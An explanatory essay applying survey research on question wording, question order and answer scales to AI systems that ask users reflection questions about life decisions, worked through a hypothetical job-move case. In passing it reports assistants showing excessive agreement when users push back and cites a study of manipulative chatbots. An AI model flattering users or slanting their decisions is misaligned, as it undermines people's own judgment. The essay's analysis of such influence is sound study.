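# What survey research on question wording and question order predicts about AI systems that ask people reflection questions

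## What is a reflection question, and what can survey research say about it?

A reflection question is one that an AI assistant asks to help a user think about a decision or a value, not to collect data. For example, if a user is unsure whether to change jobs or have a child, the assistant might ask "What matters most to you here?" instead of recommending a choice. Over decades, survey researchers have found that the wording of a question, its place among other questions and the form of the answer options can all change people's replies, and they have theories about why. An assistant also has to choose the wording and order of its questions, so the survey findings should predict something about how those questions affect the people who answer them.

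Many people now bring such decisions to an assistant. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) and kept about 639,000 from distinct users. Roughly 6% of these were requests for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job or move across the country, and about a quarter of those requests concerned work and careers. The 6% covers all requests for guidance, whether Claude replied with questions or with advice.

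### Asking instead of advising

In August 2025, OpenAI announced in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" when someone types "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" It should ask questions and weigh pros and cons with the user. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots, includes a prompt (the standing instructions an assistant works under) for a harmless chatbot used as a comparison. Under this prompt, the assistant asks open-ended questions "when appropriate", tries another angle if the user does not take one up, and pushes for no particular choice. The agent in *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives no advice even to users who ask for it.

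*Thinking Assistants* (Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni, 2023) shows how three versions of a chatbot responded to a participant who wanted to know how to choose between professional success and work-life balance. The advising version listed six strategies, including considering one's stage of life and trying out a compromise. The asking version ended with "What values are most important to you in your life right now?" The third version combined the two styles, giving a few sentences on what to consider and then asking "What aspects of your life are non-negotiable for you?"

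They recruited 80 people for an experiment in which three groups each used one of these versions and a fourth had only an empty text box. Two raters counted the reasons each person gave, without knowing which group the person was in. People who got the mixture gave more reasons than those in any other group, while some who got only questions complained that these were hard to answer and unproductive. The result favours questions backed by some knowledge over plain advice. It cannot show whether one question leads people to a different conclusion than another would, because the experiment did not compare two wordings of the same question and the raters counted only reasons.

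Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reflection Before Action* that language models tend to offer solutions based on a shallow understanding of the person's situation, because developers train them to be helpful and to satisfy users. They therefore want support for pre-decision reflection, their term for making sense of one's own circumstances and thoughts before committing to anything.

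*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists ChatGPT's study mode and a similar feature in Google's Gemini alongside such assistants. Study mode also asks questions, and it reminds students who demand the answer that working it out is a better way to learn, as Axios reported in *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025). But a homework problem usually has a right answer, so a teacher can check whether the questions led there. A question that leads to an odd conclusion is much harder to catch when someone is making a decision about their own life, because there is usually no right answer to compare it with.

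### Ana's decision

Suppose that a company in another city has offered Ana a better-paid job. Her father, who lives near her, is growing frail. She tells an assistant both facts and asks what she should do. The assistant might reply with any of these:

- "What matters most to you in this decision?"
- "What would the new job make possible for you?"
- "How would you feel if your father's health got worse while you were away?"
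- "Which weighs more with you, your career or being near your father?"

A sensible friend could ask any of the four questions, but they differ in form and in what they lead Ana to think about. "What matters most to you" is an open question, so Ana can answer in her own words and bring up anything. The question about the new job prompts her to look for good things about going. The question about her father's health has her picture an event she did not mention. That makes it a leading question in the broad sense, meaning one that suggests an answer or brings in content the person has not raised. "Which weighs more" is a closed question, with the possible answers built in. It also takes for granted that her career and her father are the two things she is weighing, an assumption called a presupposition. If Ana is mostly bored with the town she lives in, she has to reject the question to say so.

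### How survey researchers detect an effect

Ana hears only one version of the conversation, so she cannot tell whether another would have left her with a different view. Survey researchers test for this with a split-ballot experiment. NORC's *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* (2024) describes the method: researchers divide the sample at random and show each half a different version of the question. Because the split is random, the halves should hold about the same opinions beforehand. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference between the versions is the cause. A difference caused by phrasing is a wording effect, and one caused by the question before it is an order effect.

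Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people in Ana's position are asked "Which weighs more with you, your career or being near your father?" Half have just answered the question about the new job, and half the question about the father's health. In the first group 60% choose career, and in the second 50% do. With 500 people in each group, the standard error of the gap (roughly, how far chance alone tends to move it) is about 3 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 10 points. With 75 in each group, the standard error would be about 8 points, and chance could easily produce the same gap.

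Sampling error aside, the 10 points also mean that at least one person in ten would have answered differently after the other question. The true share could be higher, because people whom the order moves in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. The experiment cannot show which people would have answered differently.

### The four stages of an answer

To explain such gaps, researchers divide answering into four stages: understanding the question, retrieving material from memory, forming a judgment and giving a response. The standard account is *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000) by Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski, and Effortmark's *Book review* lists the smaller steps inside each stage, such as linking key terms to concepts or filling in missing details of a memory. The material people retrieve is made up of considerations, which are any reasons, memories or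 feelings that favour one answer. Here is how a person might answer the closed question about career and father, stage by stage.

| Stage | What Ana does | What mainly acts here |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Settles what "career" covers (the pay, or the work itself?) and how close "near" is | Wording |
| Retrieving | Recalls her father's fall last winter, or a dull year at her present job | Wording, because words serve as cues; order, because an earlier question has already brought some memories up |
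| Judging | Weighs what has come to mind and decides whether it is enough | Order, because an earlier answer can serve as a standard or a commitment |
| Responding | Fits her view to one of two answers, and decides whether she is willing to say it | Answer format |

The steps in answering a question overlap. For example, people read the offered answers as part of the question, so the answer format can change what they think the question is about, and what they remember, before they choose an answer.

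One result in Park and colleagues' experiment may reflect the retrieval stage. Participants who got questions mixed with guidance used more words about leisure than any other group, and the sample message for that version mentions "personal time", so they may have been repeating topics the chatbot had named. But the sample message for plain advice also mentions family and hobbies, and participants who got advice used fewer leisure words, so repetition cannot be the whole explanation.

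In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) judged his four-stage model still productive but in need of two supplements. One is satisficing, the idea that many respondents do only enough work to produce an acceptable answer. The other treats the interview as a conversation, in which people try to work out what the questioner wants to know. Motives and social expectations matter at least as much when the questioner is an assistant that someone has turned to for help as they do in a survey.

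### Where the comparison with surveys breaks down

Schaeffer and Presser (2003) point out that people bring to a survey interview the conversational norms and the habits of comprehension and memory that they learned elsewhere. This is a good reason to expect effects found in survey interviews to appear in other kinds of conversation too.

An assistant asks a reflection question to change how someone thinks, whereas a survey researcher tries to record an opinion without changing it. Sudman and Bradburn (1974), in *Response Effects in Surveys*, therefore treat the influence of the question as a distortion of the results. Park and colleagues intended such an influence when they built a second chatbot, for students choosing a research direction. They based it on "saying-is-believing", the idea that people become more persuaded of something when they put it in their own words and tie it to their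 own experience. So if Ana thinks differently after ten minutes of questions, that change alone is not a sign of a problem. But the same mechanism should make any slant in the questions last longer, since what Ana says goes into her own decision and not just into a researcher's data.

An assistant also adapts each question to the last answer, whereas a survey interviewer reads from a fixed list. Adapting should weaken effects at the first stage, because the assistant can use Ana's own words and clear up misunderstandings, but it probably strengthens question effects overall. In a questionnaire, one question's influence on an answer doesn't change the text of the next question. If an assistant opens by asking about her father's health, its follow-up builds on her answer about his health, so two conversations that at first differ by one sentence can end up on different subjects.

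The effect of conversation length is harder to predict. In a long conversation, more considerations come up and each question accounts for less of the total, so the effect of any one phrasing should shrink. But if an assistant tends to ask about feelings before practicalities, or keeps returning to what a person might lose, a long conversation repeats that influence instead of weakening it.

A survey respondent can refuse a question but can seldom get it rewritten, whereas Ana can tell the assistant that it has missed the point. This should weaken the effects, provided that people notice the slant and speak up. They may not do so often. In *Why This and Not That?* (2026), a study of dialogues in which an assistant supports a decision, only 9 of 232 coded replies were labelled "Pattern Disputed", which seems to cover users who rejected what the assistant had noticed about their thinking. Many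 of the others may simply have agreed. When users do object, the assistant may give way too easily, which slants the conversation towards whatever they said last instead of towards its own question. Anthropic found excessive agreement or praise from Claude in 18% of the guidance conversations where users pushed back and in 9% of those where they did not.

### A test for reflection questions

If changing a person's view is not a fault in itself, we need another test to distinguish help from undue influence. The test is whether the person would have reached a different conclusion if the assistant had asked an equally reasonable question, and whether they would mind if they found out.

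Nobody can tell from a transcript whether a question changed someone's mind. If a phrasing tipped 50 of 1,000 people towards moving, each of the 1,000 transcripts could still look fair. Anthropic acknowledges that its own data cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. A split-ballot experiment can estimate the effect for a group, and developers make decisions about groups anyway. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, describes the assistant's responses as "more like policies than individual choices" because so many people send it similar messages.

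The second half of the test resembles a rule of thumb in the same document, which calls it "a red flag for manipulation" if Claude tries to influence people in a way they would be upset to learn about. Unlike that rule, the test here applies whether or not the influence is intended, because accidental wording can change a decision just as deliberate wording can.

People can't object to how a question was asked unless they know how else it could have been asked, so their satisfaction at the end of a conversation is a poor measure of the question's effect. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations and found that users tended to look favourably on exchanges that could undermine their own judgment. In a study by Park and colleagues, participants in every group rated their own thinking about the same, although raters counted clear differences between the groups. Tarvirdians and colleagues found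 in 2025 that people thought their unaided reflections were broader and deeper than the researchers' measures indicated.

There is reason to complain only if both conditions hold. Suppose the question about her father's health makes Ana see that she has avoided thinking about who would look after him, and she decides to stay when she might otherwise have gone. She would probably be glad of the question, because it reminded her of something she cares about. Now suppose the assistant asks about the job and then about her father, and she stays, but she would have gone if it had asked the same questions in the reverse order. She would have good reason to object, because she had the same facts and feelings to draw on either way.

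## Do people have an answer before they are asked?

Ana has the same facts and feelings whichever question the assistant asks first, so perhaps the order shouldn't affect what she decides. On one view, she already has an attitude to moving stored in memory, and a question makes her look it up. A clumsy question may distort her report, but the attitude stays the same. On a rival view, she has many considerations about the move but no stored answer, so when someone asks, she forms one from the few considerations that come to mind. A different question brings different considerations to mind, so she can give a different answer without misreporting anything.

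If answers are stored, people should mostly repeat themselves when somebody asks them the same thing twice.

### The same question six months later

The American National Election Studies, a long-running series of political surveys, interviewed the same people in January and June 1980. Its questions included whether the country should try hard to get along with Russia and whether the government should provide fewer services to save money. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, report that only 45% to 55% of people typically give the same answer both times, when about 30% would do so by chance. Most of those who changed their answers in 1980 moved into or out of the middle position or "unsure". On Russia, 13% of people crossed from one side to the other, and on services 10% did.

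Philip Converse had found similar instability in surveys from 1956 to 1960, and *Nonattitudes* (Smith 1981) explains how he interpreted it. If people were changing their minds, answers four years apart should agree less than answers two years apart, but they agreed about equally well. Converse concluded that many people had no view at all and were picking an answer more or less at random, while the rest had views that hardly changed. Critics such as Christopher Achen replied that nearly everyone has a stable attitude and that vague questions make their reports of it inconsistent. Both sides assume that people can have stored answers, but they disagree about how many do.

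Zaller and Feldman gave up the assumption that people have an answer before they are asked, partly because of people like a teacher in one of their surveys. In May the teacher emphatically wanted more government spending because the country faced a crisis in education. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher seems to have had two strong opinions relevant to the question and thought of one each time, rather than having no views or misunderstanding the question.

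### Answers as samples

Zaller and Feldman build their model on three axioms:

- Ambivalence: most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues.
- Response: people answer by averaging across the considerations that are prominent in their minds at that moment.
- Accessibility: chance partly determines which considerations come to mind, and those a person has thought about recently are somewhat more likely to do so.

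The axioms do not specify how many considerations a person averages. Someone who thinks hard may use several, while someone hurrying through a list of questions may answer from only one. In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (1987), an earlier report on the same data, Zaller and Feldman thought the evidence favoured a single dominant consideration, though not conclusively.

The model also explains why people's answers fluctuate around a steady average. Suppose that 80% of a person's considerations favour the liberal side of an issue and that she draws one at random each time someone asks. Over years of interviews, she will give the liberal answer about 80% of the time and the conservative answer otherwise. A stable set of considerations would therefore also produce the steady average that Achen and others had read as a sign of a stored attitude behind the noise.

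### Ana's ten considerations

Suppose Ana has five reasons to move and five not to. When someone asks whether she should move, three of the ten come to mind at random, and she gives the answer that most of those three support. Each side has the same number of reasons, so she says yes half the time.

Now suppose the assistant first asks how she would feel if her father's health got worse while she was away, and this guarantees that her worry about his health is one of the three. The other two come from the remaining nine, of which five favour moving and four do not. She will say yes only if both favour moving, which is true of 10 of the 36 possible pairs, so the chance of a yes falls from 50% to about 28%.

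Nobody has told Ana anything new or argued with her. If the assistant had asked what the job would make possible, guaranteeing one consideration in favour, the chance would have risen to 72%. If it had asked both questions, she would have one consideration on each side and her answer would depend on the third, so the chance would return to 50%. In this model, an assistant can therefore remove the bias by asking about both sides, as long as the order of the questions has no effect.

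How far the question tilts her answer depends on how many considerations come to mind. If only one does, and the question supplied it, she never says yes. If five come to mind, including the one about her father, the chance that she says yes is 36%, and with nine it is 44%. The idea that each question has less effect in a long conversation rests on this arithmetic.

It also depends on how divided she was to begin with. The table keeps three considerations per answer and changes the mixture.

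| Considerations for and against moving | Chance of a yes without the question | Chance of a yes after the question about her father |
|---|---|---|
| 9 for, 1 against | 100% | 100% |
| 8 for, 2 against | 93% | 78% |
| 7 for, 3 against | 82% | 58% |
| 6 for, 4 against | 67% | 42% |
| 5 for, 5 against | 50% | 28% |
| 3 for, 7 against | 18% | 8% |
| 1 for, 9 against | 0% | 0% |

People whose reasons nearly all point one way hardly change their answers. The biggest fall, 25 points, is for someone who leans slightly towards going. She would usually say yes before the question and no after it.

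These figures rest on the generous assumption that the question is certain to bring up Ana's worry about her father, though the third axiom makes a recent thought only somewhat more likely to come up. The worry already had a 30% chance of being among the three considerations. If the question raises that to 65% instead of 100%, the chance of a yes falls only to 39%. But a question about a father's health could easily bring up two considerations against, such as his fall last winter and a promise to her mother, and two out of three would make her answer no. The example also gives every consideration the same weight, which real people surely don't.

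### What people had in mind when they answered

To test whether people hold such mixtures, Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 telephone survey. Interviewers asked 457 people in May, and 360 of them again in June, about government job guarantees, aid to black Americans and the level of government services. A random half answered each question and then described what had gone through their minds. The other half heard the question and, before answering, told the interviewer what came to mind about its main phrases. Coders then marked which side of the issue each remark favoured, if any.

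Between 36% and 48% of people who described their thoughts after answering showed some ambivalence, depending on the issue, compared with about 75% of those who described their thoughts first. Some of that difference may come from the method. On job guarantees, for example, interviewers asked for thoughts about government help and then asked "what comes to mind when you think about letting each person get ahead", which prompted people to consider both sides. Still, even 36% to 48% is a lot for people who had just chosen an answer.

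People's remarks also tended to match their answers. The correlation between the two (where 1 would be a perfect match) averaged .70 when people made the remarks after answering and about .40 when they made them before. People may make up reasons to fit an answer they have just given, so the lower figure is safer to rely on. Zaller and Feldman do not treat the correlations as proof that the thoughts caused the answers.

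The relation between mixed remarks and changed answers is better evidence. Among people who described their thoughts after answering, 87% to 96% of those whose remarks all favored the same side in both interviews gave the same answer both times. Among those whose remarks split evenly, only 50% to 59% did, close to the 50% that the model implies, but these groups had only 7 to 11 people per issue, so the exact percentages mean little. The pattern was weaker among people who described their thoughts before answering: 73% to 88% of those with consistent remarks repeated their answer, while the model implies 100%. Zaller and Feldman attribute this shortfall to errors in coding the remarks.

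Conflicting remarks within a single interview hardly predicted who would change their answer. The conflict that mattered was between interviews, as with the teacher, who sounded sure both times. In the 1987 report, about 40% of people made conflicting remarks within one interview, and about two-thirds did across the two combined. Ana could tell the assistant with complete conviction that she is going, and next month say with the same conviction that she is staying. An assistant that tries to be careful with undecided users could not rely on hesitation to identify her as someone a question could sway.

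There is also some direct evidence that earlier questions affect people's answers more when they have mixed feelings. Zaller and Feldman cite experiments by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues in which earlier questions raised particular considerations. Answers shifted by an average of 19 percentage points among people who called the issue very important but had mixed feelings about it, and did not shift among the others. The effects ranged from 4 points on abortion to 36 on defence spending. The groups affected varied from issue to issue, which makes the average less secure than it looks. Still, the people whose answers shifted cared about the issue, so caring does not seem to be enough to prevent the effect.

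### Does stopping to think help?

The 1987 survey contains something close to a reflection question. The interviewer began, "Before telling me how you feel about this," and then asked what came to mind. Zaller and Feldman expected people who stopped to think to draw on more considerations and so give steadier answers.

People who talked before answering did not give steadier answers. Among those who knew least about politics, the correlation between May and June answers on job guarantees was .68 for those who answered straight away and .45 for those who talked first. On aid to black Americans, the correlations were .79 and .53, respectively. Among the best informed, talking first made no clear difference to steadiness, but it doubled the strength of the link between their answers and their general political outlook.

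Part of the failure may be due to the study's design. The people who answered straight away were explicitly offered the option of saying they had no interest in the issue, and the others were not. Among the less informed, an average of 38% gave no opinion when offered this option, compared with 4% when it was not offered. The comparison is therefore between people with firmer opinions and nearly everybody.

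The failure might also be real. Experiments by Tim Wilson and colleagues found that asking people to explain their attitudes made their reported attitudes less reliable predictors, especially when people knew little about the subject. Their explanation is that people who look for reasons find the ones that are easy to put into words and neglect their feelings. Zaller and Feldman accept that this could account for their result, and say it fits their view that people answer from whatever is at the top of the head. This changes the lesson of the arithmetic above, because more considerations bring Ana closer to her overall balance only if they are a fair sample of what she cares about. An assistant that keeps asking for reasons could lead her to make a long list that includes salary and rent but leaves out missing her father, which is harder to put into words.

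Later work supports the model only in part. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) found that changing the considerations built into a question altered support on two of the four issues he tested. Including such considerations made answers only modestly more stable. Zaller later concluded that the fuller theory in his 1992 book overlooks attitudes that are harder to shape.

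People probably do store some answers. Zaller and Feldman acknowledge that people keep a judgment of other people and update it as they learn more. Ana may well have a settled feeling about her father or her present boss. Whether to move is more like a policy question, because she has to weigh things she has never had to weigh together. But she has presumably thought about it much more than most people think about government services, and Zaller and Feldman's model implies steadier answers on matters close to daily life. The survey figures are therefore more likely to overstate than to understate how easily she would change her answer.

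### Opinions about laws that nobody knows

People cannot already have an opinion about a law that does not exist, but some will give one when asked. Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked local people about an invented Public Affairs Act, and Smith reports that 33% took a side. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about the Monetary Control Act and the Agricultural Trade Act, which were real but so obscure that hardly anyone could have known about them. Between 26% and 31% offered an opinion.

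People can also have opinions on real issues without knowing basic facts about them. Smith cites a Gallup poll in which 96% of Americans had an opinion on how important a balanced federal budget was. A quarter did not know whether the budget was balanced at the time, and another 8% wrongly thought it was. Smith is careful about what to infer from this, because a person can sensibly oppose a minimum wage on principle without knowing what the current one is.

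People in the invented-law studies seem to guess what the question means and answer the question they have guessed, rather than make up answers at random to avoid looking ignorant. Smith reconstructs the reasoning of someone who supports the Monetary Control Act: I am in favour of curbing inflation, this act sounds like a plan to curb inflation, so I am in favour of it. The guess was wrong, since the act dealt with bank regulation, but the reasoning is sensible. Schuman and Presser found that answers correlated with people's confidence in the government, which would not happen if people answered at random.

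In a British national survey reported in *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010), interviewers told randomly chosen groups that Parliament was considering a Monetary Control Bill and asked how far they supported it, on a scale with a neutral middle. A significant minority rated bills that did not exist. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to do so, while people who knew about politics were less likely. The link with interest was stronger when the interviewer asked about interest before asking about the bill. Perhaps people who have just called themselves interested in politics feel they ought to have a view on a bill.

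The objection succeeds against the idea of a mental coin flip, which Sturgis and Smith also reject. It does much less to rescue stored answers. Someone who supports the Monetary Control Act because she dislikes inflation has a real opinion about inflation, and the researcher has recorded an opinion about a law. Something similar could happen when the assistant asks Ana which weighs more with her, her career or being near her father. She may never have ranked them. If she missed her last visit to him and feels guilty, she may answer "my father", and that would be a sincere report of the guilt which the assistant takes for a ranking. (How people work out what a questioner wants to know is the subject of the next section.)

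### A way to say "no opinion"

The usual remedy is a no-opinion filter, such as "Do you have an opinion on this or not?" With a filter before the question, the share of people who gave opinions on the invented and obscure laws fell from about a third to around one in ten. Less educated people had been more likely to give an opinion without the filter, and that difference also disappeared.

Filters also have large effects on ordinary questions. Smith reports that an explicit "don't know" option typically raises the share of people who choose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1978 experiment in the General Social Survey, a regular survey of American adults, 4.7% said they could not place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative when the interviewer did not mention that option, compared with 22.4% when the interviewer did. This difference may not mean that about a fifth of the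 public has no opinion and answers only because nobody offered another choice.

That conclusion is too harsh, because many people who decline to take a side are torn between both sides. In a national survey on wind energy, interviewers noted whether each person who said "don't know" had no position or could not choose, and 45% could not choose. Smith estimates that between a third and a half of those who gave no definite answer in the American election surveys of 1956 and 1960 were ambivalent. He adds that people may also say "don't know" because they are shy, value their privacy or want to finish quickly.

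The accident in Zaller and Feldman's design also supports this. In the group that wasn't offered a way to pass, people at the lowest level of political knowledge made an average of at least 2.3 relevant remarks on each issue. Because assignment to the groups was random, many of the 38% who passed in the other group could presumably have said something relevant too. They probably lacked a settled answer, which also describes the people who might want a reflection question. A survey researcher has to record either a flimsy opinion or nothing, but if Ana tells an assistant she can't rank the two, it can ask her what makes them hard to compare.

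### Predictions for an assistant

The sampling model predicts that an assistant's choice of topic will move conflicted users most. To test this, researchers could collect people's reasons on two separate days, since one conversation doesn't reliably show how conflicted someone is, and then randomly vary whether the assistant first asks about the job or the father. The two versions should lead to nearly the same answers among people whose reasons almost all point one way. The difference should be much larger among people with mixed reasons, including some who lean slightly one way and sound sure of it. If people with one-sided reasons moved just as much, the model would be wrong about how the questions affect answers.

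The invented-law studies and the filter experiments suggest that many people will answer the closed question "Which matters more to you?" even if they had no ranking before they heard it. To test this, researchers could add "or haven't you settled that?" to the question for a random half of people. If the share who name a priority drops sharply, many of the rankings in the plain version were probably made up on the spot. Some people who do have a ranking but would rather not state it will also take the added option, so researchers should ask everyone again a week later and check whether answers changed more often in the plain version, as they should if more of its rankings were made up on the spot.

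An invented ranking could do more harm in a conversation than in a survey, because the assistant may build its next question on it, for example by asking, "Since your father matters more to you, what would you need in order to feel good about staying?"

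## What do people infer from the way a question is put?

Ana has said that her father is growing frail. If the assistant asks her, "How would your father cope?", she may conclude that it has noticed a risk, because a question about coping suggests that somebody doubts he would manage. This would give her a new consideration, whereas in the sampling model a question only brings up considerations she already has.

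### The rules of ordinary conversation

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation follow a cooperative principle, by which each says what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He divided the principle into four maxims.

- Quantity: give as much information as the other person needs, and no more. Someone who asks about your day does not expect to hear that you got dressed.
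- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for. If a neighbour says the shop shuts at six, you assume she has some reason to think so.
- Relation: be relevant. If you say you are out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner, you assume that it is open.
- Manner: be clear to the person you are talking to. A doctor might say "hypertension" to a colleague and "high blood pressure" to a patient.

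People often break these rules, but listeners rely on them to work out what a speaker meant. Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a Social Context*, argues that people also rely on them when answering questionnaires, perhaps more heavily, because they can't get a proper explanation. If someone asks what a question means, a well-trained interviewer replies, "Whatever it means to you." So people look for clues in the rest of what the researcher has supplied, including the neighbouring questions and the numbers printed on a scale. For example, German students were more favourable to an undefined "educational contribution" after a question about Swedish student grants than after one about American tuition fees.

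### Answer scales as clues

In *Response scales*, Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985) asked 132 German adults how much television they watched each day. One group chose from answers ranging from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other group's answers ranged from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half ...". On the first scale, 16.2% reported more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% on the second. The sample was small, but the 21-point gap is nearly three times its standard error.

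Few people remember each evening's viewing separately, so they have to estimate. Bless, Bohner and colleagues (1992) explain that people assume the researcher knows how common each answer is and has put the usual amount near the middle of the scale. They then estimate their own viewing relative to that amount. The scale also affects what people conclude about themselves. Those who answered on the low scale, where two hours looks like a lot, later described television as a more important part of their leisure.

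*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), known as the Many Labs project, tested 13 findings on 6,344 people in 36 samples, and the television effect was one of the ten that replicated. An assistant could easily produce a similar effect. If it asks Ana whether she sees her father "daily, every few days or weekly", she may conclude that her fortnightly visits are unusually rare.

People can also take clues from the numbers on a rating scale. In another German survey, 1,032 adults rated how successful they had been in life on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". Of those given a scale numbered from 0 to 10, 34% placed themselves at the midpoint or below, compared with 13% of those given one numbered from −5 to 5. Follow-up experiments by the same researchers indicated that people read "not at all successful" as a lack of notable success when it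 was beside 0, and as outright failure when it was beside −5.

Many Labs did not test the numbering effect, but the original sample was large enough to make chance a very unlikely explanation. In one of the follow-ups, people reading someone else's answer showed the same difference in interpretation. They guessed that a student who rated his academic success at −4 had failed twice as many exams as one who gave the equivalent rating on the all-positive scale.

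### Does the next question include what you have just said?

Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988), in *Priming and communication*, asked American students how satisfied they were with life and how often they went on dates. When the general question came first, the correlation between the two answers was −.12, too close to zero to mean anything. When the question about dates came first, the correlation was .66, but it fell to .15 when the researchers introduced the two questions as a pair, with dates still first. The students may have used dating to judge their lives because they had just thought about it, but that alone doesn't explain the drop, since they had just thought about dating in both cases.

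Schwarz, Strack and Mai ran a similar study about marriage in 1991. Some people answered only a question about their marriage before the general question about life satisfaction, while others answered questions about marriage, leisure and work before it. The table gives the correlations Schwarz reports between satisfaction with marriage and satisfaction with life.

| Order and presentation | Marriage question only | Leisure, work and marriage |
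|---|---|---|
| General question first | .32 | .32 |
| General question last | .67 | .46 |
| General question last, joint introduction | .18 | .48 |
| General question last, worded to include marriage | .61 | .53 |
| General question last, worded to exclude marriage | .20 | .11 |

People who heard the joint introduction seem to have reasoned that they had already described their marriage, so the researcher must now want to hear about everything else. This inference follows from the maxim of quantity. Their correlation of .18 is close to the .20 among people explicitly told to leave marriage out. After three specific questions, the joint introduction made no real difference, because a general question can then be read as a request to sum up.

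The exact figures are unreliable. With about 50 people in each group, a correlation of .32 is compatible with a true value from about .05 to .55. Replication Index, a blog critical of this research, reports that other researchers have found much weaker order effects on life satisfaction, often too weak to distinguish from chance, and cites a 2005 meta-analysis by Schimmack and Oishi. The effect may also vary between countries. In *Life Satisfaction Judgments and Item-Order Effects Across Cultures*, Saeki, Oishi and colleagues found that Americans gave more weight than Japanese people to the best parts of their lives, particularly when they had rated the individual parts first. If the order effect is usually small, a joint introduction can reduce it only a little, so the drop from .67 to .18 should be treated with the same caution.

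Mentioning a topic first could shift Ana's answer in either direction. Suppose the assistant discusses her father's health and then asks, "And how do you feel about the move overall?" In the worked example with ten considerations, raising his health cut the chance that she favours moving from 50% to about 28%. But she may leave his health out because she has just talked about it. She then draws three considerations from the other nine, five of which favour moving, and the chance that she says yes rises to about 60%. The assistant could conclude that she wants to move, even though her answer left out her father. It could avoid this by asking how she feels "taking everything together, including your father".

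### Asking the same thing again

If a questioner repeats a question, the maxim of quantity suggests that the first answer was not what they wanted. McGarrigle and Donaldson showed this in 1974 with a standard test of children's reasoning. An adult shows a child two equal rows of objects, asks whether they have the same number, spreads one row out and asks again. In this version, 13 of 80 children said both times that the numbers were equal. When a "naughty teddy bear" disturbed the row instead, 50 of the same 80 did. The bear's interference gave the adult an ordinary reason to check again, but when the adult had moved the objects, many children apparently took the second question to be about length.

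Adults also look for a difference between two similar questions. German students rated their happiness and their satisfaction with life. The two ratings correlated at .96 when the questions seemed to come from different researchers and at .75 when they came from the same one. If an assistant asks Ana "What matters most to you?" and a few messages later "What do you really value here?", it may only be rephrasing, but she may think it found her first answer shallow and look for a different one.

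### When the inference is reasonable

Schwarz objects to calling these effects errors of judgment. In his view, respondents make sensible use of the information in front of them, while researchers break the rules of conversation by supplying meaningless details.

A calculation with invented figures shows when Ana's inference about her father would be sensible. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that he would struggle without her. She also believes that the assistant would ask "How would your father cope?" in 80% of the cases where a father would struggle and in 20% of the cases where he would manage. Once it asks, she should raise her estimate:

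(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

So the question alone should raise her estimate from 30% to 63%. But if the assistant asks everyone who mentions an ageing parent, the question is equally likely in both kinds of case, and her estimate should stay at 30%. She may therefore reason well and still reach the wrong conclusion, because she is wrong about when the assistant asks such questions. She can hardly learn that from a single conversation.

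### Questions from a fishbowl

If people draw inferences from a questioner's reasons for asking, a question should have less effect when the questioner has no reason or a bad one. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner tested this in 1982 by having people watch a questioner ask someone, "What would you do to liven things up at a party?" Observers took the question as a sign that the person was an extrovert, unless they had heard that the questions were drawn from a fishbowl. Ana could make the same kind of inference about herself. If the assistant asks what would make her feel less guilty about leaving, she may decide that she must sound guilty.

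In experiments on eyewitnesses, too, the effect of leading questions depended on what people believed about the questioner. Dodd and Bradshaw found in 1980 that leading questions about a car accident distorted people's answers when they came from the researcher, but not when they supposedly came from the defendant's lawyer. Smith and Ellsworth found in 1987 that such questions had an effect only when people thought the questioner knew about the event.

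In an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, people read a description of a man and estimated how likely he was to be an engineer, knowing that only 30% of the people in the pool were engineers. Their estimate was 76% when they believed a psychologist had written the description, and 40% when they believed a computer had assembled the same sentences at random.

### Does a machine count as a cooperative questioner?

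In that experiment, a computer replaced the psychologist and random selection replaced deliberate choice, so the result doesn't establish that people infer less from machines. The fishbowl removed the inference without any computer. An assistant's question is not random, because it responds to what Ana has just written. In Many Labs, participants answered on a computer with little involvement from the experimenters, and the television scale still affected their answers. But they presumably knew that researchers had written the scale, so this shows only that the effect persists when people answer researchers' questions on a computer.

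What Ana infers may also depend on what she thinks the assistant could know. It has never met her father, so she has good reason to discount any hint about his character or health. But she may well believe it knows how frail people usually fare after a daughter moves away, and read the question as a polite way of telling her. If it remembers earlier conversations in which she described his fall, she has more reason to think it has noticed something specific about him.

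### Saying why a question is there

Rewording a question can make clear what it covers, as the versions that included or excluded marriage did, but it does less to stop people from inferring a motive behind it. "How would your father cope?", "How would your father manage?" and "What would the move mean for your father?" differ in tone, but any of them could make Ana wonder why the assistant has brought him up.

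The assistant could instead give its reason for asking. If it asks everyone in her position the same question, it can say, "I ask everyone who is thinking of moving about the people they would leave behind." If this is true and she believes it, her estimate in the calculation above stays at 30%. If something she said prompted the question, the assistant can say, "You mentioned that he fell last winter." She can then judge the reason herself instead of guessing it.

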